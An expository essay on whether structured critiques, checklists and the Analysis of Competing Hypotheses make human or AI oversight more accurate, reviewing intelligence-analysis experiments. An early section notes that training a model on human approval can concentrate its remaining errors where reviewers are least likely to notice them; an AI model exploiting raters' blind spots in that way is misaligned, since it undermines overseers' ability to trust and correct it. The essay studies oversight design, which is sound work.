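# Whether structured critiques and evaluations make oversight more accurate

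## What counts as structure, and how could we tell that it helps?

Oversight means checking the outputs of a person or an AI system in order to accept, correct, reward or reject them. A person who checks is a rater, and an AI system that checks is an AI judge. Some outputs are easy to check because an answer key exists, but others are not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI-written legal contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify.

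Organisations often give raters a format, such as a matrix to fill in, a list of yes-or-no questions, or a rule that every comment must point to a marked passage, in the hope that raters will miss less. They have often done so without finding out whether the formats help. Western intelligence agencies, for instance, teach structured analytic techniques, which are prescribed steps for reasoning from evidence to a conclusion. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), agencies adopted most of these techniques because they looked sensible, believing that an imperfect method must be better than none. RAND, an American research organisation, also found that US intelligence had made little effort to assess whether the techniques improved analysis.

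### Why the question matters for AI

AI developers train their systems partly on ratings. People score or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. A rater's mistake can therefore affect much more than the output being rated. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that developers also use human judgement when they choose training data, audit a system and monitor it in use.

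The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this research problem "systematic human error". In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, AISI asks how to design evaluation so that raters' limited attention, prior beliefs, biases and reasoning flaws do as little damage as possible. The agenda assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle discover, and that the model knows more about the task than the raters do. For example, a judge may be unable to tell from reading code whether it will run.

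The word "systematic" matters because combining ratings can cancel out random mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had online workers check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes 80.6%. Adding more raters would not remove the mistakes that most of them share. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes one possible source of shared mistakes. Even highly trained judges may start out assuming that a model is competent, reasoning that nobody would otherwise pay them to evaluate it.

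Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that training a model to win human approval will concentrate its remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. They conclude that approval does not show that the work is correct on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed.

Scalable oversight is the general problem of how to reward and correct AI systems properly when people cannot efficiently judge what those systems do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two slightly different definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) describe making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) describe supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills. The paper adds that there is no documented case of a leading AI company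 using such oversight protocols in production. Some Google DeepMind researchers say "amplified oversight" instead because, as Jain and colleagues explain, "scalable" can also refer to covering a large number of outputs.

### Four things a format can fix

A structured format can specify any of four things: what the rater looks at, the order of the steps, how the rater records findings, and how separate judgments combine into a verdict. The table compares five formats on these dimensions. The matrix in the table comes from Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a structured analytic technique that rates each item of evidence against each hypothesis.

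| Format | What the rater looks at | Order of steps | How the rater records findings | How part-judgments combine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix | Every item of evidence against every hypothesis | Fixed | One rating per cell | Fixed tally of the evidence against each hypothesis |
| Checklist | The listed questions | Usually the order of the list, loosely | Yes or no | Varies: a count, a veto, or the rater's own verdict |
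| Rubric | The named criteria | Usually open | A level or a number of points per criterion | Usually a total, sometimes weighted |
| Span-level comment | Open, unless a list of error types comes with it | Open | A note or label on a marked passage | Open, unless a formula weights the errors |
| Free-form review | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The last column is easy to overlook, but two checklists with the same questions can lead to opposite verdicts if they combine the answers differently. For example, if one of five questions asks whether the conclusion is true, an answer with a false conclusion can still pass the other four and score 80%. If any "no" means rejection, the same answer is rejected.

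Span-level comments mainly change what raters record. A rater who must attach each comment to a passage may still read only the first page, but a second person can check the comments quickly. In the contract example, Shah and colleagues imagine another AI system that points to a flaw in a few lines, so a person only has to judge those lines. That system also chooses what the person looks at, which is a much larger change than asking raters to mark passages themselves.

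Free-form review leaves everything to the rater, who may still have a method. An experienced editor may already follow a mental checklist, in which case a written one will add less than it would for a novice. Free-form review also differs slightly from holistic judgment, which is one overall verdict or score given without scoring the parts first. A free-form reviewer may work through the parts at length before giving a verdict.

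Separating the dimensions helps show which problem a format could solve. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists known distortions in training feedback, including anchoring, where an early number pulls later estimates towards it, and satisficing, where people stop searching once they have something acceptable. A fixed order of steps might reduce anchoring, for example by having raters commit to a score before they see anyone else's. A list of things to inspect might reduce satisficing. There is little reason to expect either remedy to solve the other problem.

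If one group completes a checklist that a formula turns into a score, and another group gives a single overall score, the groups differ both in what they look at and in how the parts are combined. If one group were more accurate, we couldn't tell which difference was responsible. A cleaner test would give both groups the same questions and change only how the answers are combined into a score.

### What to measure

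Accuracy is the share of judgments that match the ground truth, the answers treated as correct, which researchers have to construct. Jain and colleagues used labels from high-quality human raters. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, accepted only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate and backed by experts or curated answer keys. Even with that standard, some judgments marked wrong could be right, which matters when the accuracy of two formats differs by only a few percentage points.

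Analysts and forecasters often give probabilities instead of verdicts. Mean absolute error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the correct ones. In the experiment by Mandel and colleagues, analysts estimated how likely it was that a detained man belonged to each of four tribes. The correct probabilities, calculated with Bayes' rule, were 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31. If an analyst answered 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the gaps would be 0.12, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.01, and the mean absolute error would be 0.085.

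The Brier score is for questions that events eventually settle. It counts the option that happened as 1 and every other option as 0, squares the gap between each value and the stated probability, and adds up the squares. Zero is the best score and 2 is the worst. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) gives the example of a forecaster who puts 75% on one of two options, which then happens: (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A common variant for yes-or-no questions counts only one of the two options, which halves every score. Because the gaps are squared, a forecaster who believes 75% gets the best average score by saying 75%, whereas with absolute gaps the same forecaster would do best by saying 100%.

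Studies of structure also report coherence, agreement between raters, and the rated quality of reasoning. All three can improve while accuracy stays the same.

A person's probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. The analyst's four numbers above are incoherent because they sum to 1.2. Replacing them with the closest coherent set (0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25) leaves the mean absolute error against the Bayes figures at 0.085, so the repair does not make them more accurate. This example is constructed, and across the real analysts in that experiment the same repair cut the average error by 35%. But coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate, for example when somebody puts 90% on the wrong tribe and splits the remaining 10% among the others. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes coherence and agreement with the truth as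 "loosely coupled" in most earlier studies.

A format can raise agreement between raters, meaning how closely different people's judgments of the same item match, just by pointing everyone at the same features. If a checklist has no question about invented sources, the people who use it will tend to agree in passing answers that contain them. Mellers and colleagues discuss a related fallback for cases where nobody knows the truth, which is to check whether one judge treats similar cases alike. They call this a "silver standard", and it calls for the same caution because a judge can make the same mistake consistently.

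The rated quality of reasoning is a score that assessors give to the argument behind a judgment, based, for example, on whether it cites evidence or considers alternatives. If a format requires those elements, they will appear whether or not the rater weighed them well. RAND proposed reviewing whether structured techniques helped intelligence products meet the agencies' own quality standards. That review would assess the writing directly, but the truth of the conclusions only indirectly. Even a real improvement in one part of the reasoning may not make the conclusion more accurate. In the tribe experiment, ACH-trained analysts were much better at recognising useful clues but no more accurate about the answer.

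### When the better format depends on the cost of an error

For accept-or-reject verdicts, overall accuracy doesn't separately show how often a rater flags faulty outputs (hits) and how often the rater flags sound ones by mistake (false alarms). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty outputs flagged and the share of sound outputs passed.

In this example, 20 of 100 answers are faulty. Raters check them once in free-form review and once with a checklist. The third row shows the result of passing every answer without reading any.

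| Method | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Right verdicts (of 100) | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free-form review | 10 | 8 | 82 | 0.70 |
| Checklist | 14 | 16 | 78 | 0.75 |
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0.50 |

Free-form review scores higher than the checklist on plain accuracy, but so does approving every answer, which gets two more verdicts right than the checklist while catching no faults. The checklist scores higher than free-form review on balanced accuracy because its users flag 70% of the faulty answers and pass 80% of the sound ones, compared with 50% and 90% in free-form review.

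Neither score settles the choice, because each assumes how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Let M be the harm from a missed fault and F the harm from a false alarm. The total harm is then 10M + 8F for free-form review and 6M + 16F for the checklist, so the checklist does less harm whenever a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. Plain accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, while balanced accuracy, with four sound answers for every faulty one, treats a miss as four times as bad. The scores disagree because the break-even ratio of two lies between one and four. The checklist is clearly better if a false alarm wastes ten minutes and a miss leaves a security hole in a payment system, but it probably isn't for a low-stakes task with expensive rechecks.

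The balance also depends on how common faults are. Suppose raters flag the same shares of sound and faulty answers as before, but only 20 in 1,000 answers are faulty. The checklist still finds four more faults, but it now adds 98 false alarms, so a miss has to be about 25 times as bad as a false alarm before the checklist is worth using. Monitoring of AI systems may resemble this second case more closely. AISI notes that a human auditor might see a stream of activity that is nearly all fine, which also makes it hard to stay attentive.

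A higher hit rate also doesn't prove that raters have become more discerning. Suppose the free-form raters became suspicious enough to wrongly flag 16 sound answers, as the checklist users did. Under the standard model of signal detection, which assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for sound and faulty answers, they would catch about 13 of the 20 faults, compared with 14 for the checklist users. Most of the apparent benefit could therefore have come from telling people to flag more, so a good study reports hits and false alarms separately.

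Trades of this kind appear in data from Shi and colleagues, who collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters, some working alone and some with one of two forms of AI assistance. On detailed unsafe plans for AI agents, panels of three unassisted raters were right 89.7% of the time, against 81.2% and 84.9% for the assisted panels. On safe plans, the assisted panels did better. Accuracy across all eight datasets differed little, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% or 64.5% with it, and doesn't show the extra unsafe plans that got through. The comparison is observational, so the assistance may not have caused these differences.

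## Did the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses make analysts more accurate?

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favoured explanation and play down other evidence. Structured techniques like his were optional at first. Critics later blamed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly on intelligence failures. According to Mandel and colleagues, the US Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 made structured techniques mandatory in producing intelligence, and other Western countries, including the UK, made similar reforms.

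Heuer called ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process" in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. A 2009 US government handbook also called it highly effective for large amounts of data, but Mandel and colleagues point out that the handbook cited no evidence. Structured techniques still have influential supporters. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue that analysts would judge the future better if agencies aligned these techniques more closely with forecasting methods.

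### The eight steps

An analyst who follows ACH works through these steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses, ideally so that exactly one of them must be true.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows. Moving along each row, rate how well the item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to 2 (highly consistent).
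4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart, and revise the matrix.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least against it counts as the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something different.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future developments to watch for, because they would support or undermine the conclusion.

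Suppose analysts want to know why a ministry's computers failed, and are considering an attack, a faulty update and a hardware fault. All three would explain why staff couldn't log in, so the analysts discard that evidence at step 4. They keep the record showing an update five minutes before the failure, because that timing would be a surprising coincidence under the other two explanations. Evidence that fits some hypotheses better than others is called diagnostic. Working along the rows is meant to draw analysts' attention to diagnostic evidence, and to stop them from going down one column collecting support for their favourite hypothesis.

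### What the scoring leaves out

Step 5 can produce odd results because it ignores positive ratings. Mandel and colleagues give an example with five items of evidence, in which hypothesis A has the ratings {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} and hypothesis B has {0, 0, 1, 0, −1}. Four items strongly support A, while only one supports B, and weakly. But step 5 favors B because A has two points against it and B has only one.

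Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating probabilities on new evidence, works differently. It multiplies each hypothesis's base rate, meaning how likely it was before the evidence came in, by the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The table applies the rule to the same example. It assumes, for illustration, that the ratings from −2 to 2 stand for probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, that either A or B must be true, and that the items are independent.

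| Item | Rating under A | Probability if A is true | Rating under B | Probability if B is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.3 |
| All five, multiplied | | 0.0656 | | 0.0263 |

If A and B were equally likely at the start, A's probability is 0.0656 / (0.0656 + 0.0263), or 71%. If B was four times as likely as A at the start, A's probability is only (0.2 × 0.0656) / (0.2 × 0.0656 + 0.8 × 0.0263), or 38%. ACH leads to B in both cases because none of its eight steps includes a base rate.

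Heuer's rule makes sense when a contradiction is nearly decisive. If the fifth item had a probability of 0.001 under A instead of 0.1, B would be about 40 times as well supported as A, and the four favourable items would hardly matter. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientists can refute a universal claim such as "all swans are white" with one counterexample but can never prove it. Mandel and colleagues suspect that ACH misapplies this idea. Most intelligence questions concern particular events, such as whether a country is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single contradictory fact rarely rules out an answer.

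The ratings are also loosely defined. "Consistent" could mean that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true, that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence, or just that the two seem to go together. ACH also doesn't define the boundary between "inconsistent" and "highly inconsistent", so analysts who agree about the evidence can reach different conclusions. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count more heavily against hypothesis B. All three give A a total of −5. An analyst who readily uses −2 gives B −6 and prefers A, one who uses it twice gives B −5 and has a tie, and one who never uses it gives B −3 and prefers B. (The paper mistakenly swaps the first and last verdicts.)

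### Fifty analysts and four tribes

These objections don't settle whether ACH helps in practice, because even a crude method could beat unaided judgment if unaided judgment is bad enough. Mandel and colleagues tested this with 50 British intelligence analysts who averaged 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to take a half-day ACH course before the experiment and then apply the eight steps. The other half took the course afterwards and could approach the task as they liked.

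To work out the detained man's tribe, the analysts had each tribe's share of the population: 5% for Acanda, 20% for Bango, 30% for Conda and 45% for Dengo. They also had 12 clues and the percentage of each tribe that fitted each clue. For instance, the man was under 40, as were 90% of the Conda and Dengo but 10% of the Acanda and Bango.

The correct answer depends on the base rates. If all four tribes are equally common, multiplying the probabilities of the 12 clues gives Acanda 36% and Conda 33%. But Conda has six times as many members as Acanda, and including the population figures raises Conda to 46% and lowers Acanda to 8%. An analyst who handled every clue perfectly but ignored those figures would pick Acanda, the least likely tribe.

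Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities that the analysts gave at the end. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, studied the same 50 people's written working. The table combines the main results of both studies. Totals are smaller where some of the working could not be classified.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
| --- | --- | --- |
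| Mean absolute error | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the clues | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Conclusion matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

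The ACH group's error was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. If ACH had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 14% of the time. The difference in the sums was not significant either. The two groups did about equally poorly at ranking the tribes and picking the right one. Guessing would get a quarter of the picks right.

Both errors were larger than 0.13, the error from answering 25% for every tribe. The analysts did better than random numbers, which had an error of 0.33, but much of their error came from giving probabilities that summed to more than one. Their probabilities summed to roughly one when the only options were "friendly" and "hostile", so the problem arose when there were more options.

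The ACH group was clearly better at recognising useful clues, as one might expect from a method that has people compare every clue across all the hypotheses. In that group, 23 of the 25 people also listed all 12 clues, compared with 17 in the other group. However, within the ACH group, people who judged the clues well were hardly any more accurate about the tribes. In the other group, people who were better at recognising useful clues tended to make fewer errors, with a correlation of −0.42. Mandel and colleagues had not predicted this difference between the groups and want to see it replicated.

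They suggest that the scoring rule may be to blame, because it discards supporting evidence when the analyst has to combine the evidence. The analysts' written working makes that explanation less convincing, since only 5 of the 25 ACH analysts relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as the method prescribes, while 19 added up evidence on both sides. The neglect of base rates and the coarse rating scale are more plausible explanations. Converting exact percentages into five ratings discards information, and 20 of the 25 ACH analysts ended up with at least two tribes tied, compared with 3 of the 16 other analysts whose rankings were clear.

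The experiment therefore tested ACH as recently trained analysts actually use it, which is what an agency needs to know before it pays for the training. It does not show how well people would do if they followed every step. More practice might change the result, but it might not change people's habits. Dhami and colleagues mention an earlier study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

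The comparison group also had instructions to consider the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, identify the most diagnostic information and explain why they rejected the alternatives. These steps cover much of the thinking behind ACH, and 16 of the 25 drew a matrix without being told to. The experiment thus compared a full eight-step procedure with a short prompt that had similar aims. Analysts with no prompt might have done worse.

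### What 25 people per group can detect

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially in a small experiment. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. In the tribe task, the group without ACH had less error, with a d of 0.43, which researchers usually regard as a small to medium effect.

With 25 people per group, the standard error of d is about √(2/25), or 0.283. An observed effect must be at least 2.01 standard errors from zero, or 0.57, to be significant at the 5% level. If ACH increases error by 0.43 standard deviations, repeated experiments would give results scattered around 0.43. The threshold is about half a standard error above that, so roughly 32% of the experiments would reach it. The other two-thirds would give non-significant results even though the harm was real. Researchers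 would need about 86 people per group to detect it 80% of the time.

So the experiment can't show that ACH is harmless, but it gives better evidence about whether ACH helps. If the method truly reduced error by 0.43, fewer than one in 500 experiments would produce a result this far in the wrong direction. In the original units, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.02 in favour of ACH to 0.11 against it. A large benefit on this task is very unlikely, but a tiny benefit, no effect and a moderate harm all remain possible.

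### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Agencies could instead correct analysts' numbers without changing how they reason. Mandel and colleagues made each analyst's probabilities sum to one, which cut the average error across both groups by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. The correction helped the ACH group more because its sums had been further from one, and it reduced the gap in error between the groups to 0.01. So most of the ACH group's extra error had come from inflated numbers, and the groups differed little in how they divided the probability among the tribes.

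Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, which is 61% below the starting point. Most of the gain from averaging came with groups of only three. But averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, because random answers that sum to one average out at about 25% per tribe, which gives an error of 0.13 on this task. A fall in error alone therefore doesn't show that a group has pooled knowledge. The ranking of the tribes is better evidence that the analysts did, because larger groups of analysts ranked them more accurately, while larger sets of random answers did not.

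The correction has similar limits. After it, the typical analyst was still slightly less accurate than someone who assigned 25% to every option, so it had removed an arithmetical mistake without adding insight. The study also used a single question with one set of correct probabilities, and the gain could be quite different on another. Still, the correction takes almost no effort, requires no training, and improved accuracy significantly where ACH did not. But it only works when people give numerical probabilities for a complete set of mutually exclusive options, which many forms of oversight don't involve.

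### Tests with less tidy evidence

Real intelligence rarely comes with exact percentages. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 Canadian graduates six graffiti cases in which the suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check, worded as "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants. Each claim had a NATO code, with a letter for the informant's reliability and a number for the claim's credibility. A1 means that the informant is completely reliable and the claim is completely credible. F3 means that the informant's reliability can't be judged and the claim is possibly true.

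Before seeing the cases, participants said what probability they attached to each of these terms. The researchers could then calculate what each person should conclude from their own probabilities. For example, a participant might read "likely" as 75% and think an F3 informant is right 55% of the time and an A1 informant 95% of the time. If the background check and the F3 informant both point to a street artist, the probability of that hypothesis is 79% by Bayes' rule. It falls to 16% when the A1 informant then says the suspect is a gang member.

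ACH did not bring participants closer to the Bayesian answers implied by their own assumptions. In both groups, participants agreed with those answers only 65% of the time about which hypothesis was more likely, and their probabilities were much closer to 50% than their assumptions warranted. ACH also did not make the two probabilities more likely to sum to one. When participants saw mirror-image versions of the same case, answers that should have matched differed by an average of 0.22 with ACH and 0.18 without it, a difference just short of significance. If participants were split evenly between the groups, a study of this size would detect an effect of 0.43 about 90% of the time, so its null results are stronger evidence than those from the tribe task. But the cases had no correct answers, so the study measured coherence rather than accuracy. The participants were also members of the public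 who learned ACH from brief on-screen instructions.

Evidence that a participant considered no better than a coin toss should have favoured neither hypothesis, but in the matrix ratings it had about 30% as much influence on the scores as evidence the participant considered certain. At that rate, three worthless informants could nearly cancel out one perfect one. People seem to have rated what the informant claimed without fully discounting for how little they trusted the informant. Karvetski and Mandel didn't collect these ratings from the other group, so they can't say whether ACH caused the problem, but ACH didn't prevent it.

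They also describe a related experiment, published with Irwin the same year, in which mock analysts gave probabilities for three hypotheses before and after using ACH. The probabilities were less coherent afterwards. The analysts' accuracy did not differ significantly from a control group's. However, averaged judgments were more accurate before ACH than after, and the gap grew as more people were included in the average. Participants also tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate pieces of evidence, and making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. A matrix with one row per item of evidence may encourage this mistake, because each row looks like a new fact.

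### Does ACH at least reduce confirmation bias?

Heuer's main aim was to reduce a particular bias. Lehner and colleagues (2008) tested for it by giving people evidence in stages and checking whether those who were confident in an early hypothesis read later evidence as supporting it. Dhami and colleagues report that ACH weakened this tendency in people without analytic experience but not in experienced analysts, who showed less of it to begin with. It did not make either group noticeably more willing to switch hypotheses. The experiment had only 24 participants, about six in each of four conditions, so a difference between two conditions would have to be around 1.3 standard deviations to reach significance, three times the size of the effect in the tribe task.

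Later experiments were less favourable. According to Karvetski and Mandel, Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which evidence arrived. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) had 191 law students investigate a suspect who initially looked guilty. Some learned ACH, and the others only received information about cognitive bias. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect and lowered their estimates of guilt by similar amounts. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

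*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes that last study in a review of earlier work and reports two new studies. In one, the researchers showed 161 staff and students at a British university the same evidence in different layouts, with the consistency ratings already filled in. They designed the case so that people who counted only supporting evidence would choose one hypothesis and people who took account of contrary evidence would choose the other. In the usual ACH layout, 62% chose the hypothesis favored by supporting evidence alone, compared with 39% when the matrix was turned on its side so that each hypothesis had its own row. With plain text, 67% chose it, about the same as with ACH.

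The two matrices contained identical information, so this result is useful to anyone designing a form. A row for each hypothesis lets people read all the evidence about it in one pass, whereas an ACH matrix requires them to keep several running totals in mind. The study tested only the layout, not the full method, and needs replication with more hypotheses.

The other study suggests that analysts may have had little bias for ACH to remove. Dhami and colleagues gave similar cases to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, and classified 66% of them as weighing evidence on both sides, 19% as relying on supporting evidence alone and 15% as relying on contrary evidence alone, as ACH prescribes. So most participants already weighed evidence in a more balanced way than ACH would have taught them. But they were given evidence that had already been rated. Confirmation bias could still affect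 which evidence analysts look for in their work, or how they rate it.

### The case for ACH

Some reviewers have judged ACH more favorably. Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, evaluated 12 structured techniques by sampling from a large body of research. He found moderate to strong evidence for three of them: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the prevailing view. Coulthart reached a similar verdict in a 2017 article, but Mandel and colleagues reject it because the ACH studies available at the time were small, often lacked a suitable control group and almost never measured accuracy. Coulthart himself concluded that weighing the evidence seems to matter more than trying to disconfirm hypotheses, and a small experiment with 21 graduate students had a similar result. This supports using some kind of matrix, but not the rule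 that only evidence inconsistent with a hypothesis counts.

Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, did measure accuracy in an early study, published in 2000, that compared structured hypothesis testing with less formal approaches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reported that he found significant advantages for the structured approach. But *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, RAND, 2016) reported that Folker ran two experiments with analysts at military intelligence centres, and that structure markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. His positive result is a reason not to dismiss the whole approach, and the difference between the two results suggests that the benefit may depend on the problem.

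RAND's pilot study examined 63 finished intelligence products. Eighteen showed at least some use of structured techniques, and Artner and colleagues judged that those papers considered a wider range of outcomes than the others, which tended to assume that current trends would continue. They presented the sample to illustrate how agencies could carry out such reviews. It provides little evidence about ACH, which is not among the techniques they listed in those papers. They also didn't check whether the papers turned out to be right. Analysts who choose to write about several scenarios will cover more outcomes whether or not a technique has improved their thinking.

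Supporters could reply that accuracy is the wrong test. Artner and colleagues compare intelligence to football scouting, which helps a coach beat the other team and doesn't have to predict the score. On this view, an analysis can be valuable because it covers the possibilities and makes the reasoning clear, even if its probabilities are no more accurate. Heuer similarly thought that, on controversial issues, ACH would leave an audit trail of what analysts considered and how they reached their judgment.

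Such a trail would be useful in oversight, where someone else often has to check the work. In the tribe experiment, however, 9 of the 25 ACH analysts drew conclusions that did not match their own revised matrices, and only one of the 25 applied the rating scale consistently across the evidence. A supervisor who read those matrices would have learned which clues the analysts considered, but could easily have been misled about why they reached their conclusions. Among the analysts who did not use ACH, every conclusion the researchers could check matched the analyst's working.

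The strongest reason to be cautious about the negative results is that the tasks were artificial. Analysts don't usually receive a truthful prisoner and a table of percentages. Mandel and colleagues answer that real problems are harder, and they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy case should succeed on a difficult one. That seems right for combining evidence, since vague and unreliable information makes it harder to assign ratings.

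It is less persuasive for the earlier steps. The tribe task supplied all four hypotheses and all 12 clues, and the graffiti cases offered two possible answers and three items of evidence. Participants therefore had no opportunity to overlook an explanation, which could be the most serious mistake in real work. A scoring rule can't help an analyst who never thinks of the right answer, but having to list the alternatives might. To find out, researchers would need cases with a known answer in which participants come up with the hypotheses themselves. They could then compare the full method with a simple instruction to list several explanations before choosing one.

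## Do argument maps, assigned dissent and looser workflows do better?

ACH prescribes both the order of an analyst's steps and how to add up the evidence. Other techniques prescribe less, or something different. An argument map shows which statements support or undermine a conclusion. Devil's advocacy means assigning somebody to disagree. Some newer software offers analysts a set of tools and lets them decide which to use and when. The US research programme CREATE funded tests of several of these ideas.

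### CREATE and its yardstick

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, planned its CREATE programme to run for four and a half years from September 2016. Teams led by George Mason, Monash, Melbourne and Syracuse universities were to build and test systems that combined structured techniques with crowdsourcing, according to IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE)*. The programme ended in February 2020, according to IARPA, about a year earlier than planned.

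CREATE's targets were for the quality of reasoning rather than accuracy. *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), a report by the Monash team, lists them as effect sizes (d) of at least 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 for the three phases. The usual measure of reasoning in US intelligence is the IC Rating Scale, a rubric based on official standards for analysis. *help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence* calls an analysis well reasoned if its arguments establish its stated conclusion. An analysis can meet that definition and still reach a false conclusion, for example if an informant lied.

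Heuer defended this kind of measure in a 2009 lecture. He argued that accuracy is a poor test of a technique because circumstances change after an analyst makes a judgment, and because it is hard to say whether a probability was right. This is a fair objection to scoring a single real forecast, but it is much weaker for an experiment in which researchers built a problem with a known answer.

A higher reasoning score is some evidence of greater accuracy, but it can't replace measuring accuracy directly. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, showed people pairs of written arguments and asked which was better reasoned. Experts picked the argument with the more accurate answer about 74% of the time and novices about 62%, where guessing would give 50%. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* warns against assuming without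 tests that the official standards promote good analysis.

IARPA had also arranged for independent testers to compare all four platforms with people working alone in Google's office software. So many of the unpaid volunteers dropped out that the testers stopped early, without any statistically useful data. The remaining evidence comes mostly from each team's research on its own system.

### Letting analysts choose the order

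The Syracuse team's platform is called TRACE (Trackable Reasoning and Analysis for Collaboration and Evaluation). In *TRACE* (2019), Xia, Østerlund and colleagues describe the dilemma behind it. Requiring analysts to use a structured technique may improve their reasoning, but the benefit seems to depend on the problem, and the technique takes effort that could have gone into the analysis. Without a required technique, analysts' biases are more likely to affect the result.

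TRACE puts a report template in the middle of the screen, with the sources on one side and optional tools on the other. Analysts can rate each source's relevance and credibility, tag passages as evidence or assumptions, list hypotheses and debate the case for and against each one. They don't have to finish one task before starting another.

In an experiment, the team compared TRACE with unaided reasoning and with a more conventional technique that prescribed the order of the steps. The team recruited US residents with at least a bachelor's degree through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and scored their reports using a codebook and a key for each case. TRACE produced higher-quality reasoning than either alternative.

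This supports the idea that a rigid sequence can get in the way, and it fits the tribe experiment, where most of the ACH-trained analysts departed from the prescribed scoring. But it does not show that freedom over the order produced the gain, because TRACE also has a template, which may remind people to include things that earn marks. The comparison was also flawed because, in 40 cases, a few people in a control condition could comment on the source material, an aid they weren't supposed to have. If commenting helps, TRACE's real advantage over unaided work could be larger than measured. The experiment rated people's reasoning and did not measure whether more of them reached the right conclusion.

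### SWARM and the professional analysts

The University of Melbourne team built SWARM, a platform where groups discuss a problem and write a report together. Tim van Gelder, a member of the team, told the government technology news site GCN (2017) that the aim was a well-reasoned analysis rather than consensus, and that the approach "requires ongoing disagreement". According to the university, SWARM was the only one of the four projects offered further CREATE funding.

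*Improving Analytic Reasoning via Crowdsourcing and Structured Analytic Techniques* (van Gelder et al., 2020) compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on SWARM with reports the analysts wrote with their organisations' normal methods and tools. The SWARM reports were better reasoned, with a d of 1.37, well above even CREATE's final target. If scores in both conditions follow bell curves of the same width, the average SWARM report would score higher than about 91% of the ordinary ones.

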